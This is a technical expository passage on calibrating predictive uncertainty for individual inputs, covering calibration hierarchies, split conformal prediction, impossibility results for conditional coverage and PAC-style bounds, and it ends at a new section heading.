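# Calibrating predictive uncertainty for each individual input

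## What it means for uncertainty to be calibrated for each input

A set of predictions is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the outcomes. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecast a 30% chance of rain. A medical model that predicts ranges is calibrated if about 95% of patients' outcomes fall inside their 95% ranges. Both percentages describe groups of cases, but someone who receives a single prediction would rather know whether the uncertainty is right for cases like their own, which is a different property and much harder to achieve.

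Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the gap with a doctor who uses each new patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10–15 mmHg. The doctor's 95% ranges may be right for 95% of all patients and yet wrong for every patient under 25. If under-25s make up 4% of patients, the ranges need to be right for only about 99% of older patients to reach 95% overall.

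### The conditional distribution and the uniform check

Let X stand for the recorded features of a case and Y for its outcome. The conditional distribution at x is the distribution of Y among cases whose recorded features equal x. For a yes-or-no outcome, one number describes this distribution, the probability of yes. For a numerical outcome, the distribution has quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that Y is at or below with probability 0.9, and the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile contains Y with probability 0.9.

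Some models forecast the entire distribution of the outcome. Write F(y; x) for the probability that the forecast at input x assigns to outcomes of y or less. Once the outcome Y is known, its position in the forecast is U = F(Y; x), a number between 0 and 1. A patient whose blood pressure falls by exactly the forecast's 20% quantile has U = 0.2. If the outcome is continuous and the forecast is correct, U is uniform, meaning that P(U ≤ c) = c for every c between 0 and 1. This is because U is at most c exactly when Y is at or below the forecast's c-quantile, which happens with probability c under a correct forecast.

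Statisticians call U the probability integral transform. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) traces its use as a criterion for forecasts to A. P. Dawid in 1984, and its popularity to Diebold and colleagues, who in 1998 proposed plotting a histogram of the U values. When Y takes only a few values, F rises in jumps, so U cannot be uniform. The usual remedy is to draw U at random within the jump at the observed outcome.

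The converse also holds. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) prove in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that, for a continuous outcome and one fixed distribution F, the value F(Y) is uniform only if Y follows F. When F is strictly increasing, this follows from P(Y ≤ y) = P(F(Y) ≤ F(y)) = F(y), where the last step uses uniformity. The result does not extend to U values pooled from many inputs, each with its own forecast, because the pool can be uniform even though every forecast in it is wrong.

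### From average to individual calibration

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) orders the definitions of calibration by the collections of inputs over which U must be uniform. The equation in each line below must hold for every c between 0 and 1.

- Average calibration: P(U ≤ c) = c, taken over the whole population of inputs.
- Group calibration: P(U ≤ c | X ∈ S) = c for each group S on a list that the analyst fixes in advance.
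- Adversarial-group calibration: P(U ≤ c | X ∈ S) = c for every group S that makes up at least a share δ of the population, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand.
- Individual calibration: P(U ≤ c | X = x) = c at every input x, or at almost every one, so that the exceptions have total probability zero.

*Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) defines the same levels of calibration for quantiles. If q(x) is the predicted 90% quantile, individual calibration at that level means P(Y ≤ q(x) | X = x) = 0.9. Analogous equations define calibration for groups and for the population.

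Individual calibration implies all the other forms, because a property that holds at each input still holds when averaged over any set of inputs. Adversarial-group calibration implies group calibration if every group on the list has size at least δ. Group calibration implies average calibration if the groups partition the population.

Calibration over coarser groups does not, in general, imply calibration over finer ones. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a forecast whose median is always too high for men and always too low for women. With equal numbers of men and women, half of all outcomes fall below the predicted median, as they should, even though the forecast is wrong for everybody. Liu and colleagues give a simpler example, a predictor that ignores the features and assigns each person the quantiles of the whole population. It is perfectly calibrated on average but does not distinguish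 between individuals.

When X is continuous and calibration must hold exactly, the size threshold in the adversarial-group definition does not weaken the requirement that almost every input be calibrated. For any fixed c, the inputs where P(U ≤ c | X = x) is highest can be collected into a group that makes up a share δ of the population. The average of this probability must equal c over both the group and the whole population, so it must also equal c over the remaining inputs. Since no remaining input has a higher probability than any input in the group, both averages can equal c only if the probability is c at almost every input. The threshold matters once the definitions allow some error, as any practical version must.

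Zhao and colleagues measure the error at an input by the area between the cumulative curve of U and that of a uniform variable. They prove that if this error exceeds ε on at most a share δ of inputs, then the error for any group making up a share δ′ > δ of the population is at most ε + δ/δ′. Near-perfect individual calibration therefore gives a stronger guarantee for large groups than for small ones. If the error is at most 0.02 for 99% of inputs, a group comprising 20% of the population has an error of at most 0.02 + 0.01/0.2 = 0.07. For a group of 2%, the bound is 0.52, which guarantees nothing because the area can never exceed 0.5.

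Individual calibration, the strictest level, is a demanding standard for a forecast of the full distribution. A deterministic forecaster gives the same distribution whenever it receives the same x, so by the converse part of the uniform check, U is uniform at that x only if the forecast equals the true conditional distribution. Such a forecaster is therefore individually calibrated if and only if its forecast is exactly right at almost every input. A randomized forecaster can be individually calibrated without meeting this condition, but with a drawback that a later section examines. Calibrating a single quantile is less demanding, since the quantile can be right at every x while the rest of the distribution is wrong.

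### Coverage of intervals

Many methods produce an interval C(x) instead of a distribution. The miscoverage level α is the share of outcomes allowed to fall outside the interval, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Barber and colleagues define the two standard requirements as follows.

- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
- Conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

These probabilities are taken over both the training data and the new case, because the interval depends on the training data. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every possible distribution of the data. The doctor in the opening example had marginal coverage but not conditional coverage.

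An intermediate requirement, between marginal and conditional coverage, is coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up a share δ or more of the population. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the property for all δ > 0 gives conditional coverage. Marginal coverage at a stricter level is enough to guarantee the intermediate property. A 99.5% interval misses 0.5% of outcomes, and even if every miss fell on one group comprising a tenth of the population, the misses would amount to 5% of that group. So marginal coverage of 99.5% implies at least 95% coverage in every group of that size. The intervals are much wider than 95% intervals would be, and they are wider for everyone.

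If a predictive distribution is individually calibrated, the interval from its α/2 quantile to its 1 − α/2 quantile has conditional coverage. An interval with conditional coverage does not give an individually calibrated distribution, because conditional coverage does not specify how often outcomes fall below the interval and how often above it. It also only sets a minimum probability that the interval contains the outcome, so an infinitely wide interval satisfies it.

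### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction easily guarantees marginal coverage by using past errors to set the width of an interval. The split version, which Barber and colleagues trace to 2002 work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, needs only a sorted list of those errors. Suppose a clinic has records of 199 past patients and wants 90% intervals.

1. Fit any prediction model to 100 of the patients.
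2. For each of the other 99, compute a conformity score, the number by which the method measures how badly an outcome fits a prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of scores. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the clinic takes the 90th smallest.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

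The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. If there are no ties, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old ones. The interval contains the new patient's outcome exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new patient. With only eight past errors, the formula requires the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite interval.

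This argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution. A poor model makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals, but coverage stays at 90%. However, the argument does not take the input x into account. In its basic form, the method adds the same margin to every prediction, whether the patient's response is easy or hard to predict.

### An example in which the narrowest intervals are the worst

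Forecasters want stated uncertainty to be calibrated and also sharp (narrow or concentrated). One way to pursue both is to search for the narrowest intervals that cover 90% of outcomes on average, but Liu and colleagues show with a small example that this can go wrong.

Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and given X = x let Y be uniform on [0, x], so larger inputs have more uncertain outcomes. Suppose we want an upper bound that Y stays below 90% of the time. The right bound at each x is 0.9x. But covering the same fraction of outcomes requires raising the bound less where x is small, so if 90% coverage is only required on average over inputs, the bound with the lowest average value covers small inputs first. It equals x for inputs up to 0.9, where it covers all outcomes, and 0 for inputs above 0.9, where it covers none.

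The table adds a constant bound for comparison. It has to solve b(1 − ln b) = 0.9, which gives b of about 0.588.

| Upper bound | Average height | Coverage at x = 0.5 | Coverage at x = 0.95 | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x up to 0.9, then 0 | 0.405 | 100% | 0% | 0.063 |
| 0.588 everywhere | 0.588 | 100% | 62% | 0.047 |
| 0.9x | 0.450 | 90% | 90% | 0.023 |

All three bounds cover 90% of outcomes on average. The lowest is the one that leaves the riskiest tenth of inputs uncovered, and it saves only a tenth of the height. Split conformal prediction does better than that here, but it still doesn't give 90% coverage at every input. If it starts from the correct mean, x/2, and has plenty of past errors, it adds a margin of about 0.294 on either side. Its coverage then matches that of the constant bound at every input, which is complete below x = 0.588 and falls to 59% at x = 1.

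The pinball loss, in the last column of the table, separates the bounds correctly. It penalizes a predicted quantile in proportion to its distance from the outcome. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.1 per unit when it is below. The expected penalty is lowest when the outcome has a one in ten chance of exceeding the prediction, which makes the prediction the 90% quantile. Fitting a model by minimizing this loss is called quantile regression. Liu and colleagues connect it to the newsvendor problem in operations research, in which a seller weighs the cost of unsold stock against the cost of running out. A seller who loses 0.9 for each unit of unmet demand and 0.1 for each unsold unit would lose nearly three times as much with the narrowest bound as with 0.9x.

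A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability, just as expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile. The standard example is the squared score, or Brier score. If an event has probability 0.3 and the forecast is p, the expected score is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) cites Holzmann and Eulert for the finding that forecasts with stronger kinds of calibration generally do better on proper scores.

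### Same stated uncertainty, or same features

Calibration can be checked in more detail than on average by grouping predictions by their stated uncertainty or by their inputs. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls the resulting properties consistency and adaptivity and states both for error bars. Dividing each prediction's error by its stated uncertainty u gives a z-score, Z. For average calibration, the mean of Z² over all predictions should be about 1. Consistency means that this mean is about 1 among predictions with the same u, and adaptivity means that it is about 1 among inputs with the same features. Either one implies average calibration.

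A constant error bar can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for individual inputs. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows this with a synthetic data set of 5,000 points whose noise grows with the size of the quantity predicted. Pernot replaces all the correct error bars with a single value, their root mean square. The z-scores have an overall variance of 1.00, but the bars are too wide where the noise is small and too narrow where it is large. Checking consistency adds nothing to average calibration here, because grouping the points by stated uncertainty puts them all in one group. Pernot argues that much of the checking in chemistry and materials science uses only errors and uncertainties, so adaptivity goes unchecked.

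Pernot treats consistency and adaptivity as separate targets, neither of which guarantees the other unless the feature and the uncertainty rise and fall together. This is true when adaptivity is checked against only one or a few features. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 1, and a coin toss decides whether the error bar is 1.41 or 0.82. The mean of Z² is 0.5 for the larger error bar and 1.5 for the smaller, so consistency fails. But the mean is 1 within any group of inputs chosen independently of the coin, so adaptivity holds for features unrelated to it. If u depends only on x, full adaptivity, meaning calibration at every x, does imply consistency, though consistency still does not imply full adaptivity. The implication holds because the predictions that share a value of u are then a collection of inputs, and uncertainty that is calibrated at each of them is also calibrated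 over the collection.

Resin and colleagues call a forecast distribution auto-calibrated if outcomes follow that distribution among the cases that received it. They describe auto-calibration as the strongest kind of calibration that can be defined from forecasts and outcomes alone, and as very hard to check when outcomes are numerical. Still, a forecaster who always gives the overall distribution of Y is auto-calibrated. Comparing forecasts with outcomes won't reveal that this forecaster ignores the inputs unless the comparison also uses the features.

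### "Individual" means relative to the recorded features

Suppose that 30% of the patients with record x have a stroke within five years. A forecast of 30% for each of them is individually calibrated. The clinic then starts to record a gene variant that 40% of these patients carry, and the stroke rate is 60% among carriers and 10% among the rest. The 30% forecast is now wrong for both of the new, finer inputs, even though the patients are the same, because adding the variant to the record changed the probability that the forecast was supposed to match.

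The uniform [0, x] example works the same way. An analyst who never recorded X cannot distinguish between cases, and the constant bound of 0.588 is the correct 90% quantile for all of them taken together. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives the general statement that, for any body of information that includes the forecast itself, a forecast is calibrated given that information exactly when it is the outcome's conditional distribution given the same information. Individual calibration is the case where the information is all the recorded features.

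In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) examines whether a final, complete record of a person would reveal their true probability of an outcome. One of his two approaches starts with groups. To find the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, one chooses characteristics such as age, sex and smoking, and uses the death rate among people who share them with Sam. The answer depends on the characteristics chosen, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The choice is not always between more and less detail. For the risk that a student, Karl, will fail a statistics exam, one could use Karl's failure rate in other subjects or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are defensible, and they generally differ.

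The rate might approach a limit as the description becomes more detailed. Dawid calls this limit "deep" risk and sees little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to gather anyway, because the group that matches Sam shrinks until it contains only Sam. For a coin, a sufficiently microscopic description might even push the probability of heads to 0 or 1.

Dawid's other route starts with the forecasts and requires them to be calibrated on every subset of cases that someone could select using only a fixed body of information. If two forecasters both meet this requirement over an endless sequence of cases, their probabilities must eventually agree. So a fixed body of information determines the probabilities, but only in the limit. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not break the requirement, and no method can guarantee to meet it however the outcomes turn out.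 A richer body of information determines different probabilities. Among the cases with a risk of 0.4 based on the coarser information, the risks based on the richer information average 0.4, just as 60% and 10% average out to 30% in the stroke example.

Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist ("there are no such things!") but keeps the concept for practical use, provided that whoever states a risk explains what it is relative to. There can be good reason to record only a few simple characteristics of each individual. The resulting forecasts distinguish less sharply between individuals, but they are more likely to be valid because each one rests on more cases.

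Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, holds that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines a way of describing the case with a way of turning descriptions into numbers. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up a rate. Höltgen adds that the description alone doesn't determine the number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same description. On this view, the reference class problem is not a real problem, because one can pick a method that one expects to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that those who defend calibration as a standard of fairness don't justify moving from a fact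 about a group to the meaning of one member's score.

That objection is weaker against the definitions in this section than against the view that a calibrated 30% is a hidden property of the patient. Under these definitions, once the population and list of features are fixed, the conditional distribution at x is a fact about cases with that record, and a forecast either matches it or does not. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes that nobody can measure an individual probability, but anyone with enough data can measure an average over a large reference class and reject a model that gets it wrong. When records are detailed, almost every x occurs only once, so the only direct evidence about the distribution at such an input is a single outcome.

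## What finite data cannot establish without assumptions

When a record includes a continuous feature, such as an exact blood level, no input repeats, so each input has at most one observed outcome, which is very little evidence about a whole distribution. A patient whose blood pressure fell by 12 mmHg might belong to a type whose pressure always falls by 12, or to a type whose pressure falls by anywhere from 0 to 30.

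Conditional coverage is much easier to achieve when inputs repeat. If the only recorded feature is the patient's blood type, a clinic can run split conformal prediction separately for each type, using only the past errors for patients with that type. The ranking argument works within each type, so the intervals have conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove this for any finite list of input values in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine past errors at each value, but for a continuous feature there are none at a new patient's exact value.

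The natural remedy is to borrow outcomes from patients with similar records. This assumes that similar records have similar outcome distributions. Several theorems show how little anyone can guarantee without such an assumption.

### Conditional coverage requires infinite intervals

If a method has conditional coverage at level 1 − α for every possible distribution of the data, the expected length of its interval is infinite at almost every input that is not an atom. An atom is an input value with positive probability, such as a blood type. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved the basic result, and the version here is from Barber and colleagues.

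Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the inputs have no atoms, the interval at any x contains any given number y with probability at least 1 − α over the training data. The interval therefore has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. A method with a 90% guarantee must return an infinite interval at least nine times out of ten, so the infinite expected length is not caused by a few extreme cases.

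A clinic could match this performance without collecting any data. For each patient, it would report the entire number line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Whatever the patient's input and outcome, the reported set would have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The theorem implies that when no single input value has positive probability, no method with the same guarantee gives more informative intervals than this one.

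The theorem also rules out a method that gives narrow intervals when the data come from a smooth distribution and wide ones only when the distribution is erratic. This is because the theorem's conclusion holds for every distribution without atoms in the inputs, however smooth.

### Two proofs

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the theorem by altering the distribution near one input so slightly that the change almost never appears in the sample. The proof starts with any distribution P without atoms in the inputs, any input x and any value y, even an absurd one such as a fall in blood pressure of 1,000 mmHg.

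1. Define a second distribution, P′. With probability 1 − ε it produces a case from P, and with probability ε it produces the single case (x, y).
2. Under P′, the input x is an atom, and every case there has the outcome y. The guarantee applies to P′ as well, so when the training data come from P′, the interval at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. The probability that a sample of n cases from P′ includes the planted case is at most nε. Without the planted case, the sample is simply a sample from P. Switching from P′ to P therefore changes the probability that the interval contains y by at most nε.
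4. Under P, then, the interval at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the probability is at least 1 − α.

If ε is one in a million, at most 0.1% of training sets of 1,000 cases include the planted case. A method with a 90% guarantee must then include a fall of 1,000 mmHg in its interval for this patient at least 89.9% of the time, even if no patient has ever had a fall above 40 mmHg.

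Markov's inequality extends the result from single values to infinite length. By this inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level b with probability at most m/b. On average, the interval misses at most a fraction α of the range from 0 to a + b, which is a length of α(a + b). An interval of length a or less misses at least b of that range, so it occurs with probability at most α(a + b)/b. As b grows, this bound approaches α. This holds for every a, so the interval has finite length with probability at most α.

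*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the result from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. Any prediction set corresponds to a test. The set for a patient with features x contains every outcome y that the test does not reject when the case (x, y) is added to the data. Coverage of 1 − α means that the test rejects the true outcome with probability at most α.

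The size of the set depends on how well the test detects false outcomes. If we replace the new patient's outcome with a number drawn uniformly from the range of possible outcomes, the probability that the test fails to reject this number equals the expected fraction of the range that the set includes. A small set therefore needs a test that usually rejects the number. But some distribution agrees with P everywhere except at x, where its outcomes are uniform over the range. The guarantee applies to that distribution too, and the training data almost surely contain no case at x that could distinguish it from P. The test can thus reject the random number with probability at most α, so the set must include at least a fraction 1 − α of the range on average.

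This derivation also covers outcomes with a limited range, where an interval cannot be infinite. If the outcome is a score from 0 to 100, a 90% guarantee requires an average interval length of at least 90. If the outcome is one of ten diagnoses, the prediction set must contain at least nine of them on average.

The two proofs differ in one detail. Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every input where the distribution has support, so their proof only needs to change the distribution at a single point. The more common definition allows exceptions with total probability zero, and a single point could be one of them. Planting a case with probability ε gives the point positive probability, so it can't be an exception.

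Conditional coverage is possible if we assume a model. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of an outcome that equals a linear function of the features plus normal noise with constant variance. With more cases than features, the textbook prediction interval is finite and has exactly 1 − α coverage at every x. This works because all cases share the same coefficients and noise distribution, so outcomes at other inputs help predict the outcome at x. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

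### Inputs that rarely repeat

Real records have finite precision, so every input that can occur has positive probability, which makes it an atom. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, extend the theorem to inputs that can repeat but rarely do. They assume that every group of inputs with probability at least δ contains a smaller group whose probability is positive but no more than ε/n, where n is the sample size. A method with distribution-free conditional coverage must then return an infinite interval with probability at least 1 − α − 2√ε, except on a set of inputs with total probability below δ.

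Suppose that a million records are equally common and the clinic has data on 1,000 patients. Each record has probability 0.001/1,000, so ε is 0.001 and 2√ε is about 0.06. For each record, a method with a 90% guarantee must therefore return an infinite interval at least 84% of the time. If the input is instead one of four equally common blood types, each type has probability 1/4, far above 1/1,000, and the theorem does not require infinite intervals. The difficulty depends on how often inputs repeat in the sample, so discrete features can cause it too.

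### Coverage for every large group

A weaker goal is the intermediate requirement described earlier, coverage of at least 1 − α within every group with a share of δ or more. Any method with marginal coverage of at least 1 − αδ meets this requirement, and Barber and colleagues prove in their main theorem that no method can do substantially better.

Let L(1 − β) be the smallest average width that intervals with marginal coverage 1 − β could have if the distribution were known. Barber and colleagues consider any method that achieves the group requirement for every distribution. Whenever the inputs have no atoms, its average width is at least the minimum, over all c between 0 and 1, of

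(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

Each value of c gives a simple method that constructs an interval with marginal coverage of 1 − cαδ, reports it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise reports the empty set. In any group with a share of at least δ, the interval covers at least a fraction 1 − cα of outcomes, so after multiplying by the probability of reporting it, coverage is at least 1 − α. Setting c = 1 gives the method that simply uses a stricter marginal level, and c = 0 gives the method that ignores the data. The theorem means that no method can have a lower average width than the best of these. Split conformal prediction can come close to this bound, since Lei and colleagues showed in 2018 that under certain conditions its intervals are nearly as narrow as L allows.

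The table gives interval widths when α is 0.05, as multiples of the width of a 95% interval based on the known distribution, assuming that the errors have the same distribution at every input. The heavy-tailed errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In all these cases the width is smallest at c = 1, so the plain method is the best one available.

| Smallest group covered (δ) | Marginal coverage needed | Width, normal errors | Width, heavy-tailed errors | Fewest past errors for a finite interval |
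|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 1.43 | 2.34 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1.78 | 5.13 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 2.07 | 11.1 | 19,999 |

With normal errors, protecting every group of 10% makes intervals 43% wider, which some users might accept. With heavy-tailed errors, the same protection more than doubles the width, and protecting groups of 1% multiplies it by five. The last column shows the minimum amount of data split conformal prediction needs to reach the stricter level.

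A thought experiment helps explain why the marginal level has to be so strict. In a "frozen" population, each possible record has a single outcome, drawn once from its conditional distribution and shared by every future patient with that record. Because no record repeats in a sample, data from a randomly chosen frozen population have the same distribution as data from the original population. A method that works for all distributions must also work for the frozen populations.

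In a frozen population, an interval that misses the outcome at some input will always miss it there. Suppose, for simplicity, that the intervals hardly change from one training sample to another. The inputs with missed outcomes then form a fixed group. This group's share of the population must be below δ, because a group with a share of δ or more and no covered outcomes would violate the requirement. If other inputs are added until the share is exactly δ, the requirement allows misses for at most a fraction α of the enlarged group, which is αδ of the population. Marginal coverage must therefore be at least 1 − αδ in each frozen population, and hence in the original one.

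The argument depends on counting every group of inputs, including arbitrary collections with no obvious common feature. Guarantees for a simpler class of groups can require much less data, as a later section explains.

### No test can confirm individual calibration

Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on fresh data can confirm that a finished deterministic forecaster is individually calibrated. Their proof relies on frozen populations.

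Suppose a test takes a data set and a forecaster and returns yes or no. If no single input has positive probability and the test returns yes with some probability κ > 0, then there is another distribution under which the test returns yes with probability at least κ, even though the forecaster's calibration error (the area measure introduced earlier) is at least 1/4 at every input.

The first step of the proof is to average the probability of a yes over all frozen populations. This average is κ because the samples have the same distribution as before, so at least one frozen population has a probability of κ or more. In that population each input has only one outcome, so U takes a single value u at each input. Its cumulative curve is a step from 0 to 1 at u, and the area between this step and the diagonal is u²/2 + (1 − u)²/2. This area is smallest at u = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

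If a test approves a perfect forecaster in 95% of samples, there is another population in which the same forecaster is badly miscalibrated for every individual and the test still approves it in at least 95% of samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that no training algorithm can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would itself be a successful test.

Checking only large groups does not solve the problem if every large group must be calibrated. Either the inputs where U is at least 1/2 or those where it is below 1/2 make up at least half of the frozen population. Since U stays on one side of 1/2 throughout that group, its calibration error is at least 1/8. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that no test can confirm adversarial-group calibration with an error below 1/8 when the size threshold is less than half the population.

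These results limit what data can confirm, but data can still show that a forecaster is wrong for a large group. A forecaster that passes such checks may still have a pattern of errors that they could not detect. The proof fails if the tester can observe several outcomes at the same input, because a frozen population would then produce the same outcome every time.

### The dispute over the impossibility results

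Liu and colleagues, whose method estimates the quantiles at each input, argue that these results do not rule out individual calibration in practice. They object that Zhao and colleagues' proof uses outcomes that do not vary at a given input, whereas the uniform check is meaningful only for continuous outcomes. When each input has one fixed outcome, even a forecaster who knew every outcome in advance would have an error of at least 1/4. On this view, the proof does not settle whether individual calibration is possible when outcomes are continuous.

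The proof does have the weakness the objection describes, but the theorem still holds. Zhao and colleagues note in their appendix that outcomes with a small spread would work as well as fixed ones. One way to construct such outcomes is to divide the range of outcomes at each input into 100 slices, each with a probability of 1% under the forecast, and then permanently assign the input one slice, chosen at random according to the slices' true probabilities. Every future outcome at that input then comes from the part of the true distribution within that slice.

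If outcomes were continuous in the original population, they are continuous here too, and a forecaster who knew the slices could pass the uniform check exactly. Averaged over the choice of slices, samples without repeated inputs still have their original distribution. But for the forecaster being tested, each input has a fixed range of width 0.01 that always contains U, so the calibration error is at least 0.245. Using more slices brings the error as close to 1/4 as one likes. Confirmation is therefore impossible even when outcomes are continuous.

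The construction does fail under a smoothness assumption, because it lets inputs that are arbitrarily close together have completely different slices. Liu and colleagues rule out such jumps with a Lipschitz condition, under which the conditional quantile changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. They also assume that the quantile is bounded and that outcomes near it are not too rare. Under these assumptions, they prove that their estimates converge to the true quantiles, at a rate discussed in a later section.

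Zhao and colleagues also mention smoothness assumptions, but they consider them hard to verify and less useful when there are many features. The argument about slices supports the first concern. If, in some fraction of samples, a test accepts that a population is smooth, it must accept this at least as often for some population made of unrelated slices. Confidence in smoothness must therefore come at least partly from knowledge of the subject, such as a physiological reason why patients with nearly equal blood levels should respond alike.

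Liu and colleagues also object that Lei and Wasserman's theorem demands too much, since it requires coverage at almost every input from a finite sample. They propose two weaker goals, which they consider more practical: that the estimated quantile approach the true one as the sample grows without limit, and that its mean squared error be small at a given sample size.

Weakening the original requirement, which is very strong, does not remove the need for assumptions. Barber and colleagues weaken it to cover only groups above a chosen minimum size, and still find no method that is essentially better than using a stricter marginal level. For mean squared error, Liu and colleagues restate a theorem from a 2002 textbook by Györfi and colleagues. It shows that for any sequence of estimators and any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a distribution for which the error does not shrink faster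 than that rate. The example has one feature, uniform on [0, 1], and a noiseless outcome that is always −1 or +1. An estimator can therefore converge in the limit and still have large errors at whatever sample size the clinic has.

Liu and colleagues accept the central point of the work they criticize, that no method can combine coverage at each input, freedom from assumptions about the distribution, and a guarantee for finite samples. They call this an "impossible triangle" and credit it to Gibbs and colleagues. Their own method gives up the second property, with assumptions that they consider mild. The remaining disagreement is over whether smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a given data set, a question the theorems do not address.

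### What marginal coverage does imply

Marginal coverage still limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026) derives two such bounds in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the guarantee holds for most inputs rather than all.

Let p(x) be the probability that the interval covers the outcome at input x. If marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, the probability of a miss, 1 − p(x), averages at most α over all inputs. By Markov's inequality, the miss probability is α/δ or more for at most a share δ of inputs. So at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 90% marginal coverage and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%.

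Marginal coverage of 90% alone cannot guarantee coverage above 50% for at least 80% of inputs, because the average can still be 90% when coverage is just above 50% for slightly more than a fifth of inputs and 100% for the rest. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for at least 90% of inputs requires marginal coverage of 99%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. The same trade-off applies to large groups.

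Colombo's other bound uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its mean when its variance is known. If V is the variance of p(x) across inputs, then at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

Replacing an unknown V with α(1 − α), its largest possible value when α is below one half, gives a version of the bound that needs no assumptions. The table compares the three bounds for 90% marginal coverage. A dash means the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

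| Share of inputs (1 − δ) | Markov bound | Cantelli bound, variance unknown | Cantelli bound, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 95% | – | – | 0.46 |

If the variance is unknown, the Cantelli bound is never better than the Markov bound where either is informative. The Markov bound is at least as high whenever α(1 − δ)/δ ≤ √(α(1 − α)(1 − δ)/δ), which simplifies to α ≤ δ. Both bounds are zero at δ = α and negative for smaller δ, so either is informative only when δ > α, where the Markov bound is higher.

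Knowing the variance of coverage across inputs can raise the guaranteed coverage. For 80% of inputs, a variance of 0.01 raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, and any variance below 0.04 raises it somewhat. In the earlier example where Y is uniform on [0, x], split conformal prediction has a coverage variance of about 0.02. For 80% of inputs, the Markov bound is 0.5 and the Cantelli bound is 0.62, while the true coverage is at least 0.73. Both bounds are cautious because they allow for the worst pattern of coverage consistent with the mean, for Markov, or with the mean and variance, for Cantelli.

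These figures average over possible calibration sets, the sets of past errors that determine the interval's width. A clinic usually calibrates its intervals once and then keeps using them. Colombo gives a version for this situation: coverage is at least 1 − (α + γ)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−2nγ²). Here n is the number of calibration cases, γ is a margin the analyst chooses, and the probability is over both the calibration set and the new input. With 10,000 cases and γ = 0.02, the guaranteed coverage in the main example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the probability stays almost exactly 80%.

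Colombo also estimates the variance on four data sets with a 95% coverage target and obtains average values between 0.007 and 0.015. At that target, the variance must be below 0.01 to improve on the Markov bound for 80% of inputs, so only some of these values would help. For 95% of inputs, the Markov bound is zero, but a variance of 0.01 would guarantee coverage of about 0.51.

These estimates cannot replace the missing assumption. In a frozen population, where each input has one fixed outcome, a fixed interval rule either always or never covers the outcome at a given input. If its marginal coverage is 90%, its coverage variance is therefore 0.09, the largest possible at that marginal coverage. Data without repeated inputs cannot rule out a frozen population, even if the coverage variance in the original population is zero. Colombo notes that, without further assumptions, no finite training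 set can guarantee a limit on the error of the estimated coverage.

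## Checking stated probabilities and error bars against the inputs

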